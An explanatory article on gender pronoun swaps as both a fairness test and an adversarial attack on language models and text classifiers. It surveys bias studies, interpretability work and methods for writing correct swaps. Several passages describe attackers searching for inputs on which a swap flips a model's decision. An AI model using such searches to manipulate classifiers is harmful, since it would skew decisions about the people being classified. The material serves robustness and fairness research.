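# Gender pronoun swaps as a test of, and an attack on, language models

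## Gender swaps, minimal pairs and adversarial examples

A gender swap is an edit that replaces the gendered words of a text with their opposites ("she" with "he", "mother" with "father") and changes nothing else. Researchers use it to test the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as smaller programs that sort comments, job applications or medical notes. If the answer to a question about a text does not depend on gender, a model should give the same answer before and after the swap. Researchers who study fairness treat a changed answer as a sign of gender bias. Those who study how reliable models are under attack treat it as a vulnerability, because someone can change the model's decision by altering a detail that should not matter.

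### From text to a decision

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, starts from this definition. In its example, after the words "So long and thanks for", the token "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To write a reply, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

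A text classifier puts a text into one of a fixed set of classes, such as toxic or harmless, or "see a doctor" or "stay at home". Many classifiers compute a probability for each class and then apply a cut-off, usually 0.5. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review with three positive words, two negative ones and a few other features. The weighted sum gives a score, z, of 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive, so the classifier labels it positive. The score z is called the log-odds, or logit, and equals the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the positive class.

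Swap tests need to measure log-odds because a pronoun can change a model's score without changing the label. Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" lowers the log-odds of two reviews by 0.4 each. The first review starts at log-odds of 0.833, so its probability falls from 0.70 to 0.61 and its label stays the same. The second starts at 0.2, so its probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and its label changes.

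A language model can also classify text. Jurafsky and Martin give it an unfinished statement about the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The logarithm of their ratio is again a log-odds score. If a company keeps the probabilities private, a tester can use only the model's final answers.

### The swapped pair

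*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short medical example: "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow." The gender swap changes two words, "female" to "male" and "She" to "He". A text and its gender-swapped copy form a swapped pair, and a model is invariant on that pair if it gives the same answer for both.

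Longer notes can be swapped the same way. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male" and keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. The main comparison also changes the first name. Because a name can hint at race as well as gender, the audit drew names from pools matched on both. It also tested gender-only and name-only swaps on 9,346 vignettes (short case descriptions).

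For free text, Demir and colleagues define invariance over the substance of a response, meaning that its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone should be about equally likely under both prompts. Requiring identical output would be wrong because advice about the male patient will contain "he" where advice about the female patient has "she", and it may word the same recommendation differently. Invariance of substance is harder to check than whether two yes-or-no answers match.

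Many papers call such texts minimal pairs, a term from linguistics for two expressions that differ in a single element. The term is broader than "swapped pair" and doesn't imply that the answer should stay the same or change. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how gender bias and factual knowledge about gender overlap inside models, replaces the subject of a prompt with its opposite-gender counterpart, such as "landlord" with "landlady", to get a different output. Likewise, in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), "the librarian" must become "la bibliotecaria" in Italian if the librarian is a woman and "il bibliotecario" if he is a man. A swapped pair is an asymmetric pair if its two texts should get different answers.

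### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model fail. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers showed from 2013 on that changes too small for a person to see could fool a classifier (recounted in Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*). Text has no exact counterpart, since a reader can always tell two different strings apart. Attacks on text are instead mostly limited to edits meant to preserve the meaning, usually by replacing words with synonyms.

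Very small edits can change a model's prediction. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" moved a sentiment classifier from negative to positive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, replace "film" with "movie". The label stays the same for the phrase "a deep and meaningful film", but flips from positive to negative for a slightly different sentence about a moving film. A model can therefore pass this kind of test on every sentence in a test set and still fail it on very similar sentences.

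*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives each word of a text x a set of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. A permitted variant of x takes one member from each set. In the notation of *S-GBT* (2026), a later paper on guarantees of this kind, a classifier f must satisfy f(x′) = f(x) = y for every variant x′, where y is the correct label. Even a ten-word text with five synonyms for each word has 6^10 variants, about 60 million, and an attacker can search among them for one that the classifier mislabels.

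If all the words that refer to the patient must change together, x has exactly one variant, its gender-swapped copy, and the requirement can be checked by comparing two outputs. An attacker who wants more variants to search has to change other parts of the text.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the answer

Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review clearly should not change the review's label, because the two words mean nearly the same thing. Replacing "she" with "he" makes the text describe a different person, so whether the answer should stay the same depends on the task. A patient's sex does not affect whether a deep cut needs stitches, but it does affect whether abdominal pain could be an ectopic pregnancy.

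Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes edits that preserve the meaning of a text ("semantic-preserving") from edits that preserve the correct answer ("label-preserving"). An edit can do either without the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which brought software testing methods to language systems, often uses the opposite kind of edit. One of its tests changes "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, which changes the meaning but not the sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test, which by their definition requires only that the edit preserve the label. A gender swap is the same kind of edit, since it changes the meaning but is meant to preserve the label.

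This affects how one can check that a test is fair. For synonyms, one can ask readers. Morris and colleagues had readers rate, from 1 to 5, how well the edits of two well-known attacks preserved meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, well below their minimum of 4. When they tightened the rules on meaning and grammar in one of the attacks, TextFooler, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) is less critical and cites earlier human evaluations in which synonym edits usually preserved both meaning and label. The difference may be partly due to what the raters were asked. Morris and colleagues point out that people will call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

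Checking a gender swap means judging whether the correct answer depends on gender, which takes medical knowledge when the text is a patient note. Asking readers whether the meaning stayed the same doesn't help, because everyone agrees that it changed.

A model can also fail by keeping its output the same when the right answer has changed. *Balanced Adversarial Training* calls these errors "obstinate", and uses "fickle" for errors in which the output changes although the right answer has not. The Italian translations include obstinate errors. Llama 2 and TowerBase, two of the models in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, rarely produced both gender forms for stereotypically male jobs, and "mechanic" was never translated as the feminine "la meccanica".

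### Three uses of the same edit

Gender swaps are most commonly used for measurement. A tester fixes a set of texts in advance, swaps all of them and reports an average. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) reports the share of predictions that stay the same when a gender word is replaced, using "She is a good girl" and "He is a good boy" as an example. One minus that share is the flip rate, the share of swapped pairs on which the decision differs. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made gender-swapped versions of 1,875 clinical cases and asked language models three yes-or-no questions: should the patient manage at home, should the patient come in, and does the case call for a test or a referral? As a baseline for the changes in the models' answers, ten physicians answered the same questions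 on part of the material, and none of them saw two versions of one case.

This kind of test only compares two outputs, so it needs no answer key, as Ribeiro and colleagues note of invariance tests in general. That makes it easy to run, but a model that answered "yes" to everything would pass. Because almost any edit changes a model's output a little, *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effect of a gender swap with that of a plain paraphrase before attributing it to gender. The swap tests only counterfactual fairness. In *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) list this alongside several other kinds, including whether a model performs worse for one group than for another.

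An attacker needs only one text on which the swap flips the decision, and can search for it. Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a goal and a set of constraints. For a gender swap, the goal is to change the model's decision, and the main constraint is that the correct decision stays the same. Even a flip rate of 1%, which may look reassuring as an average, leaves one text in a hundred on which the attack works. A collection of successful attacks, however, can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because the search discards the texts on which the decision didn't change.

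Swapped pairs can also serve as training data. In the simplest version, a developer adds a swapped copy of each training text and gives it the original's label. Demir and colleagues assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct response. For pairs where it does not, their training rewards the model for answering both prompts equally well.

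An asymmetric pair does more harm in training than in measurement or attack. In a measurement, it makes the flip rate somewhat too high. In an attack, it produces a false success, which a careful reader can discard. In training data where both versions share a label, it teaches the model a wrong answer, and the error remains in every later use of the model.

### Where the method came from

Research on fairness and research on adversarial attacks began using word swaps separately. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues gave a causal definition of fairness, under which a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. This is easy to try in text because an experimenter can change a pronoun but not a person's sex. WinoBias and Winogender, two early test sets that use swapped pronouns, followed in 2018, and in the same year Park, Shin and Fung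 used gender swaps to enlarge a training set. Synonym attacks on text classifiers date from about the same time. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) connected the two areas by treating swaps of identity words as a subset of adversarial examples. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues ran the pairs "film"/"movie" and "he"/"she" through the same substitution procedure but scored them differently. For the synonyms they searched for any sentence whose label flipped, and for the pronouns they averaged the shift in prediction over many similar sentences.

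## Why a changed pronoun can change a model's output

Models respond to pronouns because pronouns carry information about the rest of a text. In writing about work, "she" appears more often near "nurse" than near "surgeon", and a model trained on such writing learns the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a biography describes a nurse or a surgeon. Its training data contain equal numbers of each. "She" occurs in 90% of the nurses' biographies and 20% of the surgeons', and "he" occurs in the other 10% and 80%. Apart from the pronoun, the biography in question leans slightly towards surgeon, by 0.5 log-odds. If the pronoun and the other words are independent evidence about the occupation, their log-odds simply add up:

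| Log-odds of "nurse" | With "she" | With "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the text | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Pronoun | ln(0.9/0.2) = +1.50 | ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 |
| Total | +1.00 | −2.58 |
| Probability of "nurse" | 73% | 7% |

Changing "she" to "he" lowers the log-odds of "nurse" by 3.58, about seven times as much as all the other words contribute. The probability of "nurse" falls from 73% to 7%, and the label changes from nurse to surgeon.

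Given these frequencies, 73% and 7% are the correct probabilities, and training for accuracy pushes a classifier towards them. Among all biographies whose other words lean towards surgeon by 0.5, about 62% belong to surgeons. A classifier that ignored pronouns would label them all surgeons and be right 62% of the time. Using the pronoun would raise its accuracy to 84%. Unless the developer adds some other goal, training rewards using the pronoun whenever the rest of the text leaves the occupation uncertain.

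In this group of biographies, the more accurate classifier still labels every female surgeon a nurse and every male nurse a surgeon. It labels a female surgeon correctly only if someone changes the pronouns in her biography, even though her job stays the same.

### Bias in Bios

Real biographies show the same pattern. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and took each person's gender from the text. The dataset is still in use, including in a 2026 regression analysis. The task is to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation.

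De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers. The simplest, called bag-of-words, records only which words occur. Another averages word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The third is a neural network that reads the words in order. All three are much simpler than today's language models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the cause of their errors is easier to trace.

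Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised were women. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would start from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession has. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the classifiers did on women compared with men, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. In a simulation where each round of candidates consisted of the people correctly recognised in the round before, the minority gender's share shrank further every round.

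To isolate the effect of explicit gender words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles. Predictions changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. Deleting the names may account for some of these changes, because the comparison was with the original biographies, which still had first names. The study also had no paraphrase baseline to show how many predictions a harmless edit would change.

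The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. The bag-of-words classifier labeled some women's biographies correctly only after the pronoun swap. Before the swap, it had labeled 14.7% of the rappers in this group as models, and 4.8% of the surgeons as professors and 3.8% as physicians. In the corresponding group of men, it had labeled 7.1% of the paralegals as attorneys. Random sensitivity to wording would not produce such a consistent pattern.

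De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the swap shows only what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words. A person of the other gender might have had a different career or described it differently, so the swap cannot show what the classifier would predict for that person.

#### After removing the gender words

Deleting gender words is only a partial remedy. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and eleven words, including "he", "she", "his", "her", "mr" and "mrs", and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps between men and women shrank. But the gaps were still large for some occupations, and they still correlated with the share of women in the occupation (0.71 to 0.74).

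The remaining text still contained information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, new classifiers could identify the person's gender from the stripped biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The most revealing words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Several of these are ordinary gender words that a longer deletion list would have caught. But many other words that are not explicitly about gender were also correlated with it, and so acted as proxies. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting all of them would not be feasible.

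Proxies limit what a pronoun swap can reveal. If a developer strips all pronouns from the input, two texts that differ only in pronouns become identical, so the classifier gives them the same answer and its flip rate is zero. Because of proxies, it can still recognise fewer female surgeons than male ones.

Removing pronouns from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore them later. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave the original biographies to a neural network trained without pronouns, it put more attention weight on "she" than a network trained with them. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which came from other web text and already related "she" to words the network had seen in training. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what changed a prediction. Still, modern language models learn from far more text than any one task provides, so they too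 will have learned what "she" means before a developer trains them to sort biographies.

### WinoBias and Winogender

When a biography leaves real doubt about a person's job, a pronoun is at least relevant evidence. The sentences in WinoBias and Winogender leave no such doubt. Both test coreference resolution, which is working out which person a pronoun refers to.

A typical WinoBias sentence is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The developer is the person who disliked the design, whether the pronoun is "she" or "he". WinoBias pairs each sentence with a copy that uses the other pronoun. The version whose pronoun matches the majority gender in that person's occupation, according to US labour statistics, is "pro-stereotypical", and the other is "anti-stereotypical". A system that relies on the meaning of the sentence should do equally well on both.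 If it does better on the pro-stereotypical versions, the difference in accuracy measures how much it relies on the stereotype.

Winogender covers 60 occupations and pairs each with another participant, such as an accountant with a taxpayer. WinoPron, a revised version from 2024, has 360 sentence templates. In half of them the pronoun refers to the person with the occupation ("The mechanic called to inform the customer that she had completed the repair"), and in the other half it refers to the other participant. Without this balance, a system could score well by always choosing the occupation.

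### Changing the pronouns in the training data

The correlations in *Bias in Bios* suggest that models learn stereotypes from how often words occur together. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by changing the training text. It used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have published the training data and copies of the models saved at different points in training. The researchers could therefore return to an earlier point, edit the text that came next, and repeat that stretch of training with everything else in its original order.

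They first chose WinoBias pairs on which the model got the pro-stereotypical sentence right and its twin wrong. They then searched for training documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs. In documents about majority-male professions, they changed all the masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and in a separate experiment they did the reverse for majority-female professions. They repeated 500 training steps of the model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and 150 of the model with 7 billion.

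The gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical accuracy fell for both model sizes and both groups of professions. The smaller model started with the larger gap and saw the larger drop. The edits had a visible effect even though they changed only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens in each stretch, spread across 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents. An earlier experiment on the Pythia model family also reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns late in training.

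This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the test was small, with 82 and 91 sentence pairs for the smaller model and only 29 and 18 for the larger one. Nadkarni and colleagues chose pairs on which the model was biased, so some improvement on a second test would be likely even without any edit. To account for this, they also repeated the training on the unedited text. They ran each version three times because even identical runs gave slightly different models.

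The editing procedure did not check whether a pronoun referred to the person with the profession, so a document about a nurse and her brother would count the same as one about a male nurse. The result therefore concerns pronouns and professions that appear in the same document, even if they describe different people. The experiment also covers only an early part of training. Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause of the bias, and later stages also affect it. Reinforcement learning, for example, can amplify it.

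### Stereotypes and facts inside the model

If a model learns that nurses are usually "she", researchers might be able to find where it stores this association and remove it. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which each produce a single number.

In 2020, Vig and colleagues introduced an influential method for this search, causal mediation analysis. A researcher runs the model on a text and on an edited copy, and records the internal values both times. The researcher then runs the original text again, but replaces the value of one neuron or attention head with the value it had for the copy. If this moves the output most of the way towards the output for the copy, that component carries much of the effect of the edit. Vig and colleagues used this method to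 trace gender bias to small sets of neurons and attention heads. But *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis which found that the networks of components related to bias were highly unstable.

Another difficulty is that some of the gender associations a model learns are correct and useful. It should continue a sentence about a sister with "she", because the word "sister" means a female person, but the word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender. *GKnow* contains prompts of both kinds and compares how Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B process them. For each kind of prompt, the researchers looked for the smallest network of connected components, called a circuit, that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

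The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit that predicts gender from a stereotype ("The nurse identifies as") fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the prompt began with a pronoun instead ("She identifies as"). In OLMo, a single late-layer neuron that affects the probability of "she", "her" and "herself" was important both for nouns with a fixed gender and for stereotyped ones.

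The researchers then switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that mattered most for predicting gender from stereotypes. The average probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%. The model had got every factual prompt right before the change, and afterward it rated a wrong answer as more likely on about one in ten. On a benchmark that contained only stereotypes, the change would have looked like an improvement.

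The overlap is partial, since the stereotypical answers lost about twice as much probability as the factual ones. Switching neurons off entirely is also crude, and a more precise intervention might separate the two better. But the result explains why it's hard to make a model ignore pronoun swaps in pairs where gender is irrelevant without damaging its answers on asymmetric pairs, where the answer should change.

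#### Gender neurons

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons that respond mainly to one kind of gendered language. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences, and selected neurons that were clearly more active for one category than for the other two. On the larger of its two datasets, most of these neurons were in the first three layers, with a small rise towards the final layers.

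In one test, the models rewrote sentences in a given gender while the neurons for the other two were switched off. The effect on word choice was slight. The largest increase was in Llama's feminine sentences, where the share of feminine words rose by 0.89 percentage points, or about one extra word in 110. The corresponding increase for Qwen was 0.17 points. The two human readers saw a clearer difference. They judged that 94% to 99% of the rewritten sentences had the intended gender, compared with 85% to 87% without the intervention. One of them also thought the meaning changed more often with the intervention.

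Which neurons count as "gender neurons" depends heavily on how they are selected. You and colleagues tried two existing methods, which tended to pick neurons in later layers. With one of them, the same test on Llama lowered the share of feminine words by more than 4 points, even though the goal was to write feminine sentences. The late OLMo neuron in *GKnow* need not contradict the early neurons that You and colleagues found, because a model has to process the gender words in its input and later produce gender words in its output, and different layers may be mainly responsible for each step.

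### When the pronoun belongs to someone else

Stereotypes are only one reason a pronoun can affect an answer. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* that a model's choice of pronoun for one person can depend more on somebody else's pronoun than on stereotypes.

Kumar and colleagues used the WinoPron templates and left out the pronoun, so that the model had to choose "he" or "she" for, for example, a mechanic who had completed a repair. Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender, so an unbiased model should choose each pronoun half the time. They then added a sentence in front, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready. That pronoun refers to the customer, whose gender has no bearing on the mechanic's. As a control, they used irrelevant sentences without pronouns, such as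 "The sky is blue."

On single sentences, the choices of four of the five models correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role seems. Adding the extra sentence removed this correlation in all of them except Llama 3.1 8B, where a weaker one remained when the other person was a man. In most models, the other person's pronoun now predicted the choice better than the stereotype, the grammatical form of the pronoun or the order of the two options. All five models tended to repeat the gender of the other person's pronoun. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was among the most strongly affected, although it had looked almost unbiased on single sentences. The control sentences generally had smaller effects, though not in Llama.

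Kumar and colleagues also asked whether this was more than simple repetition. WinoPron has 180 pairs of templates, each with one sentence about the person with the occupation and one about the other participant. Either sentence can come first with its pronoun filled in, and the model then completes the other. The researchers score feminine pronouns as +1 and masculine ones as −1, average the product of the two pronouns, and measure how much that average changes when the order of the sentences is reversed. They then subtract the changes in the average of each pronoun on its own, which include the effect of uniform repetition. If anything is left, the dependence on the other person's pronoun is "irreducible".

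That was the case for 19% of the pairs in Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% in Llama, 27% in gpt-oss-20b, 39% in Gemma 3 12B and 52% in Phi-4. These figures are shares of template pairs, not error rates or flip rates. A pair counted if it met the criterion with either order of the answer options, and the order made a large difference. In gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs met the criterion when the masculine option came first, but only 3% did when the feminine option came first.

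Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models misread who did what in the sentence. When Kumar and colleagues asked the models which of the two people the missing pronoun referred to, they answered correctly only 45% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that takes the blank to refer to the customer has a good reason to reuse the customer's pronoun, so its mistake would be only indirectly about gender. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how much the same sentences would influence people.

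#### Keeping track of a stated pronoun

Even when a text states the right pronoun for someone, mentioning a second person can lead a model to choose the wrong one. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, built a dataset called RUFF to test "pronoun fidelity", the ability to keep using the pronoun a text has given a person. For example, an accountant might first appear in a sentence about "her stomach", and the model must then choose the pronoun in a later sentence about the accountant's charges. Up to five sentences about someone else with a different pronoun can separate the two.

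The 37 models that Gautam and colleagues studied usually did well without extra sentences about another person, although they were significantly more accurate with "he" than with "she", and less accurate still with singular "they". Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. The two people who tried a sample of the task were each right 99.8% of the time.

The errors differed by type of model. Models that process text only from left to right, as the models behind chatbots do, mostly repeated the other person's pronoun, and did so more often as the number of extra sentences grew. With five extra sentences, Llama 2 70B was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four pronouns. Models that process text in both directions did better, and as the text got longer, a growing share of their errors matched the pronoun they would have produced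 without any context.

The findings of Kumar and colleagues are consistent with this, but their test measures something different. RUFF has a correct answer, so a changed pronoun is an error. In the mechanic example, either pronoun is acceptable, and the problem is that the choice depends on an irrelevant detail. Repetition can explain most of the errors that Gautam and colleagues found in left-to-right models, but it does not fully account for the dependence that Kumar and colleagues found.

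Both results mean that a changed answer after a gender swap is not always a sign of a stereotype. If a patient note also mentions a daughter or a male nurse, changing the patient's pronouns alters which pronoun came last and whether the people in the text share one. Either could affect the output, even if the model doesn't associate the patient's illness with one gender more than the other.

Trinley and colleagues studied how three influences combine on RUFF in ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters: the pronoun the text gives for the person, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the occupation. They transplanted parts of a model's internal state from one text to another and found that all three influenced the choice of pronoun at once. A simple weighted combination of the three matched the models' actual probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" with a similarity of 0.915 to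 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out the correct influence, the pronoun stated for the person, made little difference to the match and sometimes improved it. Leaving out both of the others usually reduced it most. But the stated pronoun alone still scored between 0.70 and 0.98, so the measure is lenient and the high scores don't prove that the three influences are the whole explanation.

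Switching off attention heads gave more direct evidence. In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, disabling 11 heads that retrieve the pronoun belonging to an occupation cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, disabling a single head that copies the most recent pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Each test used only 50 examples, and the results varied between models. The same heads seem to process both the stated pronoun and the stereotype, much as *GKnow* found that factual and stereotypical gender share components. Trinley and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer and make different mistakes on this task.

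## Writing a correct swap

A swapped pair is a fair test only if the copy reads as well as the original. If the swap leaves "him" where "his" belongs, or changes only some of a person's pronouns, a model may change its answer because of the error rather than the gender. Most gendered words in English have one clear opposite, but two very common pronouns have two. "Her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers".

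| Role in the sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she | they |
| Object | him | her | them |
| Before a noun | his | her | their |
| Standing alone | his | hers | theirs |
| Reflexive | himself | herself | themselves, themself |

"Her" appears twice in the feminine column and becomes "him" when it is an object and "his" before a noun. "His" appears twice in the masculine column and becomes "her" before a noun and "hers" when it stands alone.

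*It's All in the Name* (2019), a study of swaps that include first names, gives the example "her teacher was proud of her". The correct copy is "his teacher was proud of him", because the first "her" comes before a noun and the second is an object. A program that always replaced "her" with "his" would write "his teacher was proud of his". In the other direction, "His doctor said the decision was his" becomes "Her doctor said the decision was hers", because the first "his" comes before a noun and the second stands alone.

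### Choosing the right pronoun

One solution is to combine a two-way list of word pairs with part-of-speech tags, which label the grammatical role of each word. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) uses the tags to determine whether "her" is an object or a possessive. This method takes little computation and leaves words that aren't on the list unchanged. It goes wrong when the tagger mislabels a word or when a listed word has a second meaning. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives examples of errors from biographies altered with a word list. "Bachelor of Science" became "Spinster of Science", and in another text "his" changed to "her" while "himself" stayed, so a single phrase referred to the same person as both female and male.

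Demir and colleagues choose between "him" and "his" using fixed rules about the neighbouring words. If "her" follows a verb like "gave" or comes before a word like "tomorrow", the program writes "him". Otherwise it writes "his". "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" correctly becomes "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it." The rules take very little computation, which mattered because the program had to rewrite every response that a model produced during training. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can fail on rare constructions. "I gave her report to the surgeon" might be one, because "her" follows "gave" but belongs to "report". A program that checked only the verb would write "I gave him report to the surgeon."

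The third option is to have a language model make the edit. Gourabathina and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the gender-swapped cases for their triage benchmark. They gave it a list of things to swap, an instruction to keep all other medical content exactly as written, and a worked example about a patient recovering from a hip replacement. The list has "he/his/him" on one side and only "she/her" on the other, so the model must work out which form each sentence needs. A language model can also handle names and abbreviations and tell the people in a text apart, which a word list can't. But it requires one model call per text, and it may still change other words.

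It may also leave gendered words unchanged. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, a project to gender-swap whole novels, asked ChatGPT in July 2026 to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. In a sentence about the narrator's dog and a Finnish woman who cooks breakfast, ChatGPT changed the dog's pronouns but not the woman's gender. Draelos attributes this to stereotypes in the model. A single sentence is weak evidence for that, but the possibility should worry testers. A model with a stereotype might skip exactly the swaps that go against it, and the unswapped texts would then count as pairs on which the answer stayed the same.

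Draelos's own program uses a list of more than 930 mappings to swap everything except the ambiguous pronouns, which it replaces with "him/his" or "her/hers". A language model then chooses between the two forms, and the program checks that the choice is a permitted one. For a whole novel, applying the list takes less than five minutes and the model's choices take a few hours. Draelos read all of the swapped *Gatsby* and counted about 42 corrections, some of them matters of taste, in 3,407 sentences (1.2%). The automatic check can't catch a wrong choice between two permitted forms. In one sentence, for example, David "put his arm through her abruptly", where the right word was "hers".

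A developer can also train a model for this task. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) trained one on nearly 100,000 human-written edits that changed gender, age or ethnicity. The user gives the model the text, the word to change and the target group. The model's rewrites were closer to human-written ones than those of two rule-based tools.

### Swapping twice

Swapping a text twice should return the original word for word. Each version is then the exact swap of the other, and it makes no difference which came first.

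The easiest way to make a swap irreversible is to make the replacements one after another. If the first rule turns "man" into "woman", the next turns every "woman", including the new ones, into "man". Demir and colleagues avoid this by replacing all words in a single pass. Their pronoun rules are also reversible, because they depend only on the surrounding words. In "I gave her the report", the swap leaves "gave" unchanged, so the same rule applies when swapping back.

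One-way replacements also prevent a second swap from restoring the original text. Draelos changes "mayoress" to "mayor" but leaves "mayor" alone, because modern readers would find "mayoress" odd. Titles cause the same problem. If a list turns both "Mrs" and "Ms" into "Mr", the original title can't be recovered from "Mr" alone. This does little harm in a novel, but in a test it means that texts about women are edited differently from texts about men, so a difference in results between the two swap directions may come from the editing.

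### Texts about several people

Demir and colleagues' program swaps every gendered word on its list, whoever the word refers to. "His advice to his son" becomes "Her advice to her daughter". The text stays coherent, but two people have changed gender, and either change could be the reason the tested model gives a different answer. To change only one person's gender, the program or model doing the swap has to identify which words refer to that person.

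In *FAIRPAIR*, Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) instructed GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to change John to Jane and leave everything else the same. In a correct edit, "his father" becomes "her father" and the father remains a man. The model wrongly changed Donald Trump's pronoun in a passage that began with John, a secretary, so that Mr Trump was not saying how "she" would handle a decision. In another incorrect edit, of a passage about a man called Ivan and his uncle, the pronouns switched from "he" to "she" halfway through.

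Even a correct one-person swap can make a text harder to follow. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) gives an example in which "he marveled at her energy" becomes "she marveled at her energy". The original involves two people, but the swapped version could be about a woman admiring herself. If a model misreads it, the cause is this ambiguity and not necessarily a stereotype.

Stories about families are harder still to swap. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, used GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, so that the narrator and the other party could each be a man or a woman. Their instructions keep bystanders' genders unchanged, so if the narrator has other children, listed as "(17M, 8M)", they stay male. The narrator's partner is an exception, so if the narrator changes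 from a man to a woman, his wife becomes her husband. If the wife was pregnant, the narrator is now pregnant instead, and the symptoms and any remarks about them move to the narrator too. The rewritten story makes sense, but being pregnant is different from having a pregnant wife, and a changed verdict could be due to that difference. If a swap would destroy the conflict altogether, GPT-4o is supposed to return "shift not logical".

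Sharma and colleagues had crowd workers read 100 of the rewritten posts, and the workers judged 97.2% to be internally consistent. In a separate audit of 50 posts, the other party had the intended gender every time, but the narrator did in only 92%. One likely reason is that narrators call themselves "I", so few words in a post reveal their gender.

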